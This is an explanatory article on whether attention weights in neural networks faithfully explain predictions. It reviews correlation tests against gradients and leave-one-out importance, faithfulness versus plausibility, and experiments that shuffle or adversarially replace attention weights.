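# Attention weights as explanations of neural network predictions, and how dataset complexity affects their reliability

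## What attention weights are and what it would mean for them to explain a prediction

Attention is a component of many neural networks that combines a set of vectors (lists of numbers) into one vector by taking a weighted average. The weights in that average are called attention weights. There is one for each position in the input, and they are non-negative and sum to 1. For example, a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative computes a weight for each word in a review, which determines how much the vector at that word's position counts in the average used to make the prediction. The weights are easy to extract and display, so researchers and developers often present them as an explanation of the prediction, assuming that the words with large weights are the ones that mattered. Since 2019, researchers have debated whether this assumption is correct.

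Attention comes from machine translation. Earlier translation networks encoded the whole source sentence as a single fixed-length vector and did badly on long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) instead had the network compute a new weighted average over the source sentence for each word of the translation. They also plotted the weights as a greyscale grid, with English words on one axis and French words on the other, to see which English words counted most for each French word. When the network translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it put the weight for "zone" on "Area", as a bilingual reader would.

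Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, then built the transformer, the architecture of today's large language models, around attention. They noted that attention might also make models more interpretable. Researchers have continued to use attention to explain predictions. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed studies from January 2020 to January 2024 on explaining attention-based models, mostly models that combine several kinds of input, such as images and text. It found that attention-based techniques were the most common form of explanation.

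### From words to a prediction

Much of the early dispute concerned a small text classifier that *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) describes. It first replaces each word with a vector, which is 300 numbers long in most of the paper's models. An encoder then turns these vectors into a second series of vectors, one per position, usually mixing in information from the surrounding words.

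Their main encoder was a bidirectional LSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the text one word at a time and updates a vector, the hidden state, at each step. Learned gates control how much of the old state is kept. The bidirectional version runs one LSTM from left to right and another from right to left, and joins their hidden states at each position. The resulting vector $h_t$ at position $t$ can carry information from any word in the text. Bahdanau and colleagues, who used a closely related encoder, expected each vector to contain mostly information about the words near its position, because recurrent networks represent recent inputs best.

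Next, a scoring function gives each position a number $e_t$. It compares $h_t$ with a query $q$, a vector that stands for what the network needs at that point. In question answering the query encodes the question. A plain sentiment classifier has no question, and a vector of learned numbers can take its place. Two scoring functions dominate the literature. Additive attention, which Bahdanau and colleagues introduced, is a small neural network of its own:

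$$e_t = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 q)$$

Here $v$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ hold numbers that the network learns, and tanh squeezes every entry into the range from −1 to 1. Scaled dot-product attention, from Vaswani and colleagues, multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of the vector length $m$:

$$e_t = \frac{h_t \cdot q}{\sqrt{m}}$$

The division keeps the scores from getting too large. If the entries of both vectors are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $m$, so longer vectors produce larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores make the gradients of the next step, the softmax, almost vanish, which slows training. Jain and Wallace ran their experiments with both functions and got broadly comparable results.

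The softmax turns the scores into attention weights. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_{s=1}^{T} \exp(e_s)}$$

Finally the network averages the encoder's vectors with these weights and passes the result to an output layer, which has learned numbers $\theta$ and a function $\sigma$ that converts its result into probabilities:

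$$h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$$

Many models make two transformed copies of each vector, a key and a value. They compute the scores from the keys and the average from the values. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) describes this general scheme. The small classifier uses $h_t$ for both the scores and the average.

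Ordinary training adjusts the scoring function along with the rest of the network, only to make the predictions more accurate. It sets no target values for the attention weights, so any explanatory value they have is a by-product.

### A three-word example

If a review consists of the words "tedious overlong film" and the scoring function gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of the scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by this total gives attention weights of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The output layer then receives the sum of 66.5% of the first position's vector, 24.5% of the second's and 9% of the third's.

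The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights. Larger differences concentrate more weight on the highest-scoring word. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 keep the words in the same order, but the weights become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The weights must sum to 1 even in a review where no word indicates the sentiment. They are also never negative, so a weight of 0.665 on "tedious" doesn't show whether the word pushed the prediction towards "negative" or "positive".

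To show the weights to a user, a developer usually draws a heatmap, which displays the text with darker shading behind words that have larger weights. "Tedious" gets a dark patch, "overlong" a pale one, and "film" almost none. Jain and Wallace give a real example in which their classifier rated a long review as strongly negative and the heatmap highlights "waste" in "what a waste of time". They observe that it is tempting to conclude that "waste" was largely responsible for the rating.

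The arithmetic alone doesn't support that conclusion. By construction, 0.665 is the first position's share of the average. The reader of the heatmap also assumes that the vector at that position represents only the word "tedious", and that a vector with a large share of the average has a large effect on the prediction. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) reject the first assumption for models of this kind. They argue that the weighted sum itself is transparent, but that it combines intermediate vectors, and the recurrent encoder that produced those vectors may have mixed or moved the information from the original words.

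### Explanations that are part of the model

An attention explanation uses attention weights, either raw or combined in some way, to identify which inputs mattered for a prediction. It is an intrinsic explanation, one that people read directly from part of the model. Older examples are the coefficients of a linear regression and the branches of a decision tree. A post-hoc explanation instead comes from a separate procedure applied after training, such as deleting words one by one and recording how the output changes.

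Researchers do not apply these labels consistently. Madsen and colleagues list attention in recurrent models among the intrinsic methods. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, classify the analysis of attention as post-hoc, as do Kibria and colleagues. Both choices make some sense because the model computes the weights while making its prediction, but an analyst interprets them afterwards.

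Calling attention an intrinsic explanation does not make it accurate, even though the model used the weights to make its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs evidence, and that attention should face the same tests as any post-hoc method. Attention needs these tests because only one part of the network is a readable weighted average, and the encoder below it is still opaque.

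### Faithful and plausible

Those tests should establish faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model's output depended on, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on keeping the two apart. In their example of the danger, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that looks sensible but is wrong about the model. United States law also requires a lender that refuses a loan to give the applicant its principal reasons, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that these reasons must accurately reflect the basis of the decision.

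Attention heatmaps make it easy to confuse a plausible explanation with a faithful one. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that an attention pattern is plausible when high weights fall on words that look relevant, while a faithful account of a model may seem odd to people because the model solves the task in a way no human would. The match between "zone" and "Area" is evidence of plausibility. Bahdanau and colleagues reported that the alignments agreed well with intuition, which is encouraging for a translation system but doesn't establish what the output depended on.

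Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. Anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation was true of the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. A measurable benefit to users does not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had no connection with how the model reached its answers.

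Researchers therefore have to test faithfulness indirectly, and the indirect tests do not always agree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls validating faithfulness an open problem for this reason. Shanklin and colleagues show that each of three established measures can rank the same two explanations in the opposite order from another measure. Two of them can disagree because one checks whether the highlighted words are enough by themselves to sustain the prediction, while the other checks whether removing those words weakens it. If a review contains both "tedious" and "dreadful", and either word is enough for a negative prediction, highlighting "tedious" alone passes the first check and fails the second.

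A heatmap is also limited because it assigns one number to each word. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this format to an assumption of linearity, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. The phrase "not good" breaks this assumption because the effect of each word depends on the other. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation of a complex model will be faithful in every case, and propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that may vary with the task, the model and even the individual input. A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering. If they are right, no single verdict on attention will hold in every case, and any assessment of it has to consider the properties of the dataset.

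### "The" explanation or "an" explanation

Some of the disagreement since 2019 is about what "explanation" means. Jain and Wallace take it to mean an exclusive account of the prediction, in which the words a heatmap highlights are responsible for the prediction and a heatmap that highlights quite different words cannot also be right. On this view, if very different weights would have produced the same prediction, one cannot say that the model made the prediction because of the weights it had.

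Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reply that attention scores serve as "an explanation; not the explanation". They treat an explanation as one of several true accounts. In the review with "tedious" and "dreadful", pointing to either word is correct, even though pointing to the other would be too. Jain and Wallace had partly anticipated this reply. They allow that attention might identify enough evidence for a prediction without identifying all of it, and that some users could accept this, but they would prefer a model to highlight every plausible reason. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the demand for a single account is well-defined for people who want to understand the whole link between input and output. They add that some definitions in the literature require an explanation only to be plausible, and that the proper test of plausibility would be to ask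 people.

Calling attention "an" explanation, one of several possible, has since become a common defence of using it to explain predictions. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), a physics paper, reports a consensus that attention maps provide at least "an" explanation. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the replies to the two 2019 papers and found work on both sides, so "consensus" is too strong a word. Even if attention is only one explanation among several, it still has to be a true one. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) makes the same argument for a model that predicts which statutes apply to a legal case, but also tests it by removing the sentences with the highest attention scores and checking how the predictions change.

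### The measuring tools

Tests of this kind require measures of how much a prediction changed, how much each word mattered, and how much two sets of weights differ. Much of the later work uses the measures Jain and Wallace chose.

For predictions they use the total variation distance (TVD). It adds up the differences between two predicted distributions over the possible labels and halves the sum:

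$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |\hat{y}_{1i} - \hat{y}_{2i}|$$

The distance is at most 1. With two labels, it is the change in either label's probability, so if the probability of "negative" falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the distance is 0.30.

Feature importance is how much an input feature, such as a word, affects the output under some stated measure. Leave-one-out importance, the more direct measure, is the TVD between the model's prediction on the full text and its prediction with one word deleted. Gradient importance is the absolute value of the derivative of the output with respect to the input entry that marks the word's presence, or roughly how fast the output would change if that entry changed slightly. Changing a word can affect the output through the word's vector and through the attention weights. Jain and Wallace blocked the second route when they computed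 gradients, so their gradients measure a word's effect while its attention weight stays at the value shown in the heatmap. Leave-one-out importance includes both routes because the model recomputes everything after the deletion. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither measure is definitive. Real words do not change by tiny amounts, and a text with a word missing may be unlike anything in the training data.

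They compare attention weights with an importance measure using Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, which depends only on the order of the numbers. A pair of words agrees if both lists rank the same word higher. With no ties, τ is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones, and 0 indicates no correspondence. Suppose that deleting "tedious" shifts the prediction by 0.30, deleting "overlong" shifts it by 0.02, and deleting "film" shifts it by 0.10. The attention weights rank "overlong" above "film" and the deletions rank it below, while the other two pairs agree, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

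This measure has a weakness in long texts. A review of 179 words, the average length in one of Jain and Wallace's datasets, contains 15,931 pairs of words, and many of those pairs may involve words that hardly matter. Jain and Wallace concede that such words may add noise and lower the correlation. They also concede that how high τ must be for the weights to count as reliable is subjective.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two attention distributions are. It compares each of them with their midpoint $\bar{\alpha} = (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)/2$:

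$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}[\alpha_1 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}] + \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}[\alpha_2 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}], \qquad \mathrm{KL}[p \,\|\, r] = \sum_t p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{r_t}$$

The JSD is 0 for identical distributions. For texts of any length, it reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, when two distributions put all their weight on entirely different words. Swapping the weights of "tedious" and "film" in the example gives a JSD of about 0.25. The JSD compares the weights at each position and ignores what the positions contain, so moving weight to a neighbouring word changes the JSD as much as moving it to the far end of the review, even where the encoder has given the neighbours nearly the same vector.

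## Comparing attention weights with other measures of importance

If attention weights show which words mattered, ranking words by attention weight should give roughly the same order as ranking them by a direct measurement of their effect. The correlation test checks this. For each text in a test set, a researcher ranks the words by attention weight and by another importance measure, then computes the correlation between the two rankings. The average and spread of these correlations summarize the results across the test set.

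Jain and Wallace ran the test on twelve datasets, using Kendall's τ and two importance measures, gradients and leave-one-out deletion. In seven datasets, the model chooses between two classes. It predicts the sentiment of film reviews, in single sentences (SST) and at full length (IMDB); whether a tweet mentions an adverse drug reaction (ADR); whether a post is about hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups); whether an article is business or world news (AG News); and, from hospital discharge summaries, whether a patient has diabetes and whether an anaemia is acute or chronic. Four datasets involve question answering, one on CNN news articles and three on short artificial stories (bAbI) where the answer depends on one, two and three supporting sentences respectively. In the last, SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

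They compared the bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) with a much simpler averaging encoder. This encoder passes each word's vector through a small layer separately, so the resulting vector contains no information from the other words. The table gives their average correlations, with a separate figure for each predicted class where they report one.

| Dataset | Average length in words | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, averaging encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
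|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.34 / 0.33 |
| IMDB | 179 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
| ADR tweets | 20 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.29 / 0.40 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.14 |
| AG News | 36 | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.35 / 0.32 |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.44 / 0.38 |
| Anaemia | 2,188 | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.42 / 0.44 |
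| CNN | 761 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, one fact | 8 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| bAbI, two facts | 67 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| bAbI, three facts | 421 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| SNLI | 14 | 0.36 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.54 / 0.59 / 0.53 | 0.44 / 0.43 / 0.44 |

A τ of 0.4, typical of the BiLSTM on the classification tasks, means that the two rankings agree on 70% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. On 20 Newsgroups the agreement is barely above chance, although the classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.94. Agreement also varies a good deal between texts. The standard deviation of τ on SST is about 0.2, so attention matches the gradients closely in some sentences and hardly at all in others.

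Statistical significance is not very informative here. The correlation between attention weights and gradients is significant for nearly every IMDB review but for fewer than 60% of SST sentences, even though the average correlations are almost the same. Jain and Wallace point out that a long text has enough words for even a weak correlation to be significant.

The averaging encoder does much better on every dataset. On the classification tasks it was also about as accurate as the BiLSTM, though it was markedly worse at answering questions. The chain rule helps to explain the better correlations. Jain and Wallace hold the attention weights fixed when they compute gradients, so in a two-class model the gradient for the word at position $t$ is

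$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_t} = \sigma'(\theta \cdot h_\alpha) \sum_{s=1}^{T} \alpha_s \left(\theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}\right)$$

where $x_t$ is the input entry that marks the word's presence. In the averaging encoder, a word affects only its own vector, so the sum shrinks to the single term containing $\alpha_t$. The word's attention weight is then a factor in its gradient, and some correlation is built in. In the BiLSTM, a word can affect the vectors at every position, and its gradient depends on all of their weights. Jain and Wallace also suspected that this mixing caused the BiLSTM's weak correlations.

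They give two reasons to doubt that noise from unimportant words explains attention's weak correlation with the other measures. Gradients and leave-one-out scores correlate with each other better than attention correlates with either, by more than 0.2 on average, with SNLI the only exception. Attention's correlation with leave-one-out scores is also about 0.375 higher in the averaging encoder than in the BiLSTM. Noise should have lowered the correlations between gradients and leave-one-out scores, and those in the averaging encoder, too.

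Jain and Wallace report that attention weights agree better with other measures of importance on the ADR and Diabetes datasets, where a few words are strong evidence for the positive class. Their averages only partly support this. The correlation between attention weights and leave-one-out scores is higher for tweets that the model classified as mentioning a drug reaction than for other tweets (0.40 against 0.29), but lower for patients it classified as diabetic than for other patients (0.38 against 0.44).

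### When the other measures disagree too

A low correlation between attention weights and another measure of importance shows a fault in attention only if the other measure is right. Jain and Wallace don't regard either of their measures as definitive, but they argue that anyone who relies on attention should be worried that it correlates poorly with several reasonable measures. This argument depends on those measures agreeing with each other.

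Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, tested this with five newer methods:

- LIME masks words at random many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions.
- Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline input to the real one.
- DeepLIFT compares the activations inside the network with those for a reference input.
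- Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP build on Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT respectively. Both approximate Shapley values, which average a word's contribution over all the orders in which the words could be added.

They used Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM and DistilBERT, a small transformer. A transformer has many sets of attention weights, so they combined these weights across layers with a procedure called attention rollout. Two of their datasets (SST-2 and IMDb) consist of single texts, and the other three (MNLI, SNLI and Quora) require a judgement about a pair of texts. They trained each model three times and explained 500 random test examples each time. The table shows the range of average τ values.

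| Model and task | Attention compared with the five methods | The five methods compared with one another |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, single texts | 0.11 to 0.25 | 0.44 to 0.97 |
| BiLSTM, pairs of texts | 0.01 to 0.32 | 0.16 to 0.81 |
| DistilBERT, single texts | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.04 to 0.55 |
| DistilBERT, pairs of texts | 0.05 to 0.27 | 0.00 to 0.60 |

The highest figures in the right-hand column come from methods that work in largely the same way, such as Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP. On DistilBERT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP correlate at only 0.04 to 0.18, depending on the dataset, although both approximate the same quantity.

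Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention. Besides citing the general disagreement, they point out that explanations that look alike can have uncorrelated rankings. In one SST-2 example, nearly every method highlighted the word "technically", yet the average τ was 0.01. They also doubt that a single ideal ranking exists. If two words together make a contradiction, it is unclear which should rank higher.

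Their results support this conclusion better for some models than for others. For the BiLSTM on single texts, where much of the dispute began, the five methods agree with one another reasonably well and attention is the outlier, so the objection does little to defend attention. The objection is strong for DistilBERT. On IMDb, attention rollout agrees with each of the four other methods better than LIME does, so a low correlation gives no particular reason to doubt attention.

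Their alternative is less convincing. They suggest trying several methods and having people judge whether the explanations fit human intuition for the task, possibly alongside other diagnostic tests. These judgements measure plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg's argument against using them to establish faithfulness applies here too.

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in what the methods measure. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of this kind depends on choices such as what it means for a feature to be absent and which baseline to compare the input with. They think it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2023), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, hold nearly the opposite view, that a trained model can have only one true importance ranking for a given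 decision, so if two methods disagree, at least one is unfaithful. This seems too strong. Deleting a word and changing its vector slightly are different interventions, and a model can respond to them differently without either measurement being wrong.

### Rank order and the size of the scores

Jukić and colleagues also think that Kendall's τ exaggerates the disagreement. In their toy example, one method gives the seven words of a sentence scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 and 1.00, and another gives them 0.06, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.80. Both methods identify the same word as the only important one. But they rank the six unimportant words in opposite orders, so they disagree on the order of 15 pairs of words and agree on only 6, which gives a τ of −0.43.

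They recommend adding Pearson's correlation coefficient, which uses the scores themselves. For attention weights $\alpha_t$ and importance scores $g_t$, with means $\bar{\alpha}$ and $\bar{g}$, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (\alpha_t - \bar{\alpha})(g_t - \bar{g})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (\alpha_t - \bar{\alpha})^2 \sum_t (g_t - \bar{g})^2}}$$

Small differences between unimportant words hardly affect $r$, which is 0.99 in the toy example. Jukić and colleagues compared four of Neely and colleagues' methods (all except LIME) on four datasets, which gives 24 comparisons per model. For the BiLSTM, Kendall's measure exceeded 0.5 in 8 comparisons and Pearson's in 16. For DistilBERT, the counts were 0 and 5.

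These counts overstate the difference somewhat, because 0.5 is harder to reach for τ than for $r$. For two variables with a joint normal distribution, an $r$ of 0.5 corresponds to a τ of only 0.33. Pearson's coefficient also has the opposite weakness to Kendall's, because one dominant word can bring it close to 1 even if the methods disagree about all the other words. This is a problem when a prediction depends on several words.

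Pearson's coefficient may be the better tool, but there is little sign that it would have overturned the findings about attention. Jukić and colleagues compared post-hoc methods only with one another. Neely and colleagues included attention and got similar results when they also calculated Pearson and Spearman correlations (Spearman's is another rank correlation).

Another way to ignore unimportant words is to compare only the top of each ranking. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) did this for models that summarise news, counting how many of the *k* highest-ranked features two methods share. Attention and DeepLIFT agreed most, peaking at 0.75 on XSum and 0.6 on CNN/DM, which has longer documents. Attention and LIME agreed poorly on both. However, agreement tends to rise as *k* grows, because two lists that cover the whole document must match. Neely and colleagues add that nobody has a systematic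 way to choose *k* across models and tasks.

Attribution scores can also be tested without a second explanation method. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses such a test for language models. The researcher removes random sets of sources from the model's input and records how much the probability of its original answer changes. The sum of a set's attribution scores is the predicted change, and the evaluation score is the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual changes. This avoids the problem of conflicting methods by comparing attributions with the model's own behaviour, and it tests groups of sources as well as single ones. But it assumes that effects add up, and a model may behave oddly when parts of its input are missing.

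In *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025), explanations based purely on attention performed notably worse than SHAP and gradient-based methods. The paper's preliminary look at some sentences also found only weak and inconsistent correlations between raw attention weights and Shapley interaction values, which measure the joint contribution of a pair of features.

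### Comparing weights with the vectors they multiply

All of these comparisons concern input words, but the network applies attention weights to the encoder's vectors. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, asked whether attention at least picks out the most informative vectors. Their yardstick was mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

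$$I(H;Y) = \sum_{h,y} p(h,y) \log \frac{p(h,y)}{p(h)\,p(y)}$$

Here $H$ is a vector produced by the encoder and $Y$ is the model's output. Since the vectors are continuous, Wen and colleagues grouped them into 50 to 200 clusters and used the cluster labels as the values of $H$. They then took the vector with the highest attention weight in each text and estimated how much information these vectors carried about the outputs. They repeated this for the second-highest weight, the third-highest, and so on. If attention weights reflect importance, the information should fall steadily from each rank to the next. They measured how well the results matched this order using a version of Kendall's τ that penalises mistakes near the top more heavily.

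The results were far better than those for words. Across eleven of Jain and Wallace's datasets and three kinds of encoder, the average correlation was 0.80 for additive attention and 0.45 for dot-product attention. The BiLSTM with additive attention, Jain and Wallace's main model, averaged 0.92. Correlations were lower for question answering and SNLI than for classification.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether the attention component had learned to find the informative vectors, or whether the encoder had moved information into the vectors that received high weights. When they froze the encoder's vectors and retrained the attention component from scratch, the correlation stayed the same or rose slightly. When they froze the attention weights and trained the rest of the network, the correlation fell on every dataset, by between 0.07 and 1.70. This is good evidence that additive attention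 learns to find informative vectors.

The ranking was unreliable when the weights were nearly equal, so a small difference in shading is weak evidence of a difference in importance. Replacing the softmax with a variant that tends to spread the weights further apart maintained or raised the correlation in 85 of 99 model settings.

These findings are compatible with the weak correlations for words, because attention in a BiLSTM can give high weight to informative positions even when the information there comes from other words. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not connected the vectors to the input, and readers need that connection to interpret a heatmap. Because their measure also pools whole test sets, it shows that highly weighted vectors tend to be informative but cannot confirm that attention identified the right vector in any particular text.

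### What a good correlation leaves out

Even a perfect ranking by importance omits the direction of each word's effect. Attention weights are never negative, and leave-one-out importance counts a large rise in the model's confidence the same as a large fall. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, designed a test for this. It takes the feature $x^*$ with the largest explanation weight in absolute value, removes it, and measures the change in the model's confidence in the class $c$ that it originally predicted:

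$$\Delta C = f_c(x) - f_c(x \setminus x^*)$$

A positive weight should go with a positive $\Delta C$, because removing a word that supports the prediction should reduce confidence in it. If the signs differ, the explanation counts as a violation. For raw attention, a violation occurs whenever removing the most attended feature makes the model more confident.

Liu and colleagues tested nine explanation methods on nine datasets, measuring how often the feature ranked most important counted against the prediction (a violation). They averaged the results over three ways of removing a feature. In models with a single attention layer on top of another encoder, raw attention had a violation rate of 31%, compared with 43% for random weights. In two transformers that answer questions about images, the rates were 45% and 47%, so the most attended feature was almost as likely to count against the prediction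 as one chosen at random. Violations also became more common as the researchers added layers to the simpler models.

Multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight reduced the violation rate in the simpler models to 7%. Liu and colleagues mainly credit the gradient's sign, but their own breakdown suggests that its size matters at least as much. On AG News, raw attention had a violation rate of 28%. Using only the sign of the gradient lowered it to 18%, while using only its absolute value, which leaves every weight positive, lowered it to 7%. The absolute value adds no information about direction, so its improvement must come from selecting a different top feature.

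Attention weights were arguably never meant to show whether a word counts for or against the model's prediction, but people often read a heatmap of them as showing evidence for the prediction. In Liu and colleagues' example of a negative review, raw attention has to give "good service" the same sign as "horrible garbage".

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, asked whether showing people attention helps them, if it does correlate well with importance. They assigned 180 participants to nine groups. One group saw only a network's classifications of bird photographs, and the others also saw one of eight kinds of explanation. The participants then judged which images the network would classify correctly. Those who saw heatmaps did not do significantly better than those who saw no explanation. Explanations based on concepts such as stripes, or on how an image would have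 to change to get another label, did help. Participants rated the heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1 out of 9 for usefulness, and the alternatives between 6.1 and 7.4.

Despite its title, this study tested heatmaps from five post-hoc methods, including LIME, rather than attention weights. It called these heatmaps "attention" explanations, but the network was VGG-16, a convolutional network with no attention layer. Akula and Zhu also assumed, based on earlier work, that such heatmaps correlate with importance in image classification. Their results are a reason to doubt that heatmaps help people predict a model's mistakes, but they are not direct evidence about whether attention is faithful.

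### An inverse ranking of genes

The correlations so far have been weak but mostly positive. *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules* (Ali, 2026) found a negative one, using gene activity in blood samples from 39 people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and 37 without. The model was a graph attention network, in which each gene is a node, links connect related genes, and attention weights determine how much information each gene takes from its neighbours. Biologists sometimes treat genes with high attention in such models as candidate findings.

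Ali compared each gene's average attention with its permutation importance, which is the loss in performance after shuffling the gene's values among the participants, and with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. Across 475 genes, attention had a Spearman correlation of −0.35 with permutation importance and −0.22 with SHAP. Among the top 100 genes, the correlations were −0.57 and −0.41. Permutation importance and SHAP had a weak positive correlation with each other (0.27). None of the top twenty genes by attention were in the top twenty by either of the other measures.

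The model may have learned little for importance scores to explain. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random person with ADHD above a random person without it, was 0.644 in the main check. Models trained on shuffled diagnoses averaged 0.613, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.327). Importance scores for such a model must be very noisy, but noise should push a correlation towards zero, so a clearly negative correlation needs another explanation.

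Ali does not settle on a mechanism but suggests that attention was following some technical or structural feature of the data, such as the total amount of RNA in a sample or the number of links a gene has. Several high-attention genes rose and fell with markers of many unrelated blood cell types, as they would if they reflected the overall RNA yield. The number of links could produce an inverse ranking because graph attention networks normally make the weights over a gene's neighbours sum to 1. A gene with many links therefore tends to have a low average weight per link, while changing its value can affect more of the network.

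## Replacing the attention weights and watching the prediction

A correlation test needs a second measure of importance, which may be wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the attention weights and recording whether the prediction changes. If a heatmap highlights "tedious", but the model would have made the same prediction with nearly all the weight on "film", then the learned weights are not the only ones that fit the prediction. Jain and Wallace ran this counterfactual test in two ways: they shuffled the weights at random, and they searched for weights as different as possible from the learned ones that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the correlation results but challenged these experiments.

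### Shuffling the weights

The classifier first processes a text as usual. Jain and Wallace then keep the encoder's vectors but randomly shuffle the attention weights among the positions, so the weight on "tedious" might move to "film". The output layer makes a new prediction from the new weighted average. They do this 100 times for each text, measure the TVD between each new prediction and the original, and take the median.

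The BiLSTM rated the review containing "what a waste of time" as strongly negative, and shuffling the attention weights changed the predicted probability by a median of 0.006.

Shuffling nearly equal weights is bound to change the prediction little, so a small change is surprising only if the original weights were concentrated on a few words. Jain and Wallace therefore plotted the median change in the prediction against the largest weight in each text. In many texts, one word had a large weight and shuffling still made hardly any difference. Someone reading a heatmap of those weights would have concluded that one or two words decided the prediction.

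Shuffling did change the predictions for patients whom the model had classified as diabetic, and Wiegreffe and Pinter note that it also considerably affected question answering with CNN articles. But according to Bibal and colleagues, Mohankumar and colleagues repeated the test in 2020 on LSTMs for several tasks, including sentiment analysis, question answering and paraphrase detection, and again found that the outputs changed little.

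### Searching for adversarial attention

Random shuffles are a blunt tool, because most of them are not especially far from the original weights. Jain and Wallace therefore also looked for adversarial attention, a distribution sought out because it differs greatly from the learned one while the prediction stays nearly the same. For a text $x$ with learned weights $\hat{\alpha}$, they search for $k$ such distributions at once:

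$$\max_{\alpha^{(1)},\ldots,\alpha^{(k)}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{JSD}[\alpha^{(i)}, \hat{\alpha}] + \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{JSD}[\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)}]$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}[\hat{y}(x,\alpha^{(i)}),\, \hat{y}(x,\hat{\alpha})] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i$$

The first sum increases as the alternative weights get farther from the learned weights, and the second increases as the alternatives get farther from each other, so the search returns a varied set. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the largest change in the prediction that still counts as no change. Jain and Wallace set it to 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, where there are many possible answers and small changes to each can add up.

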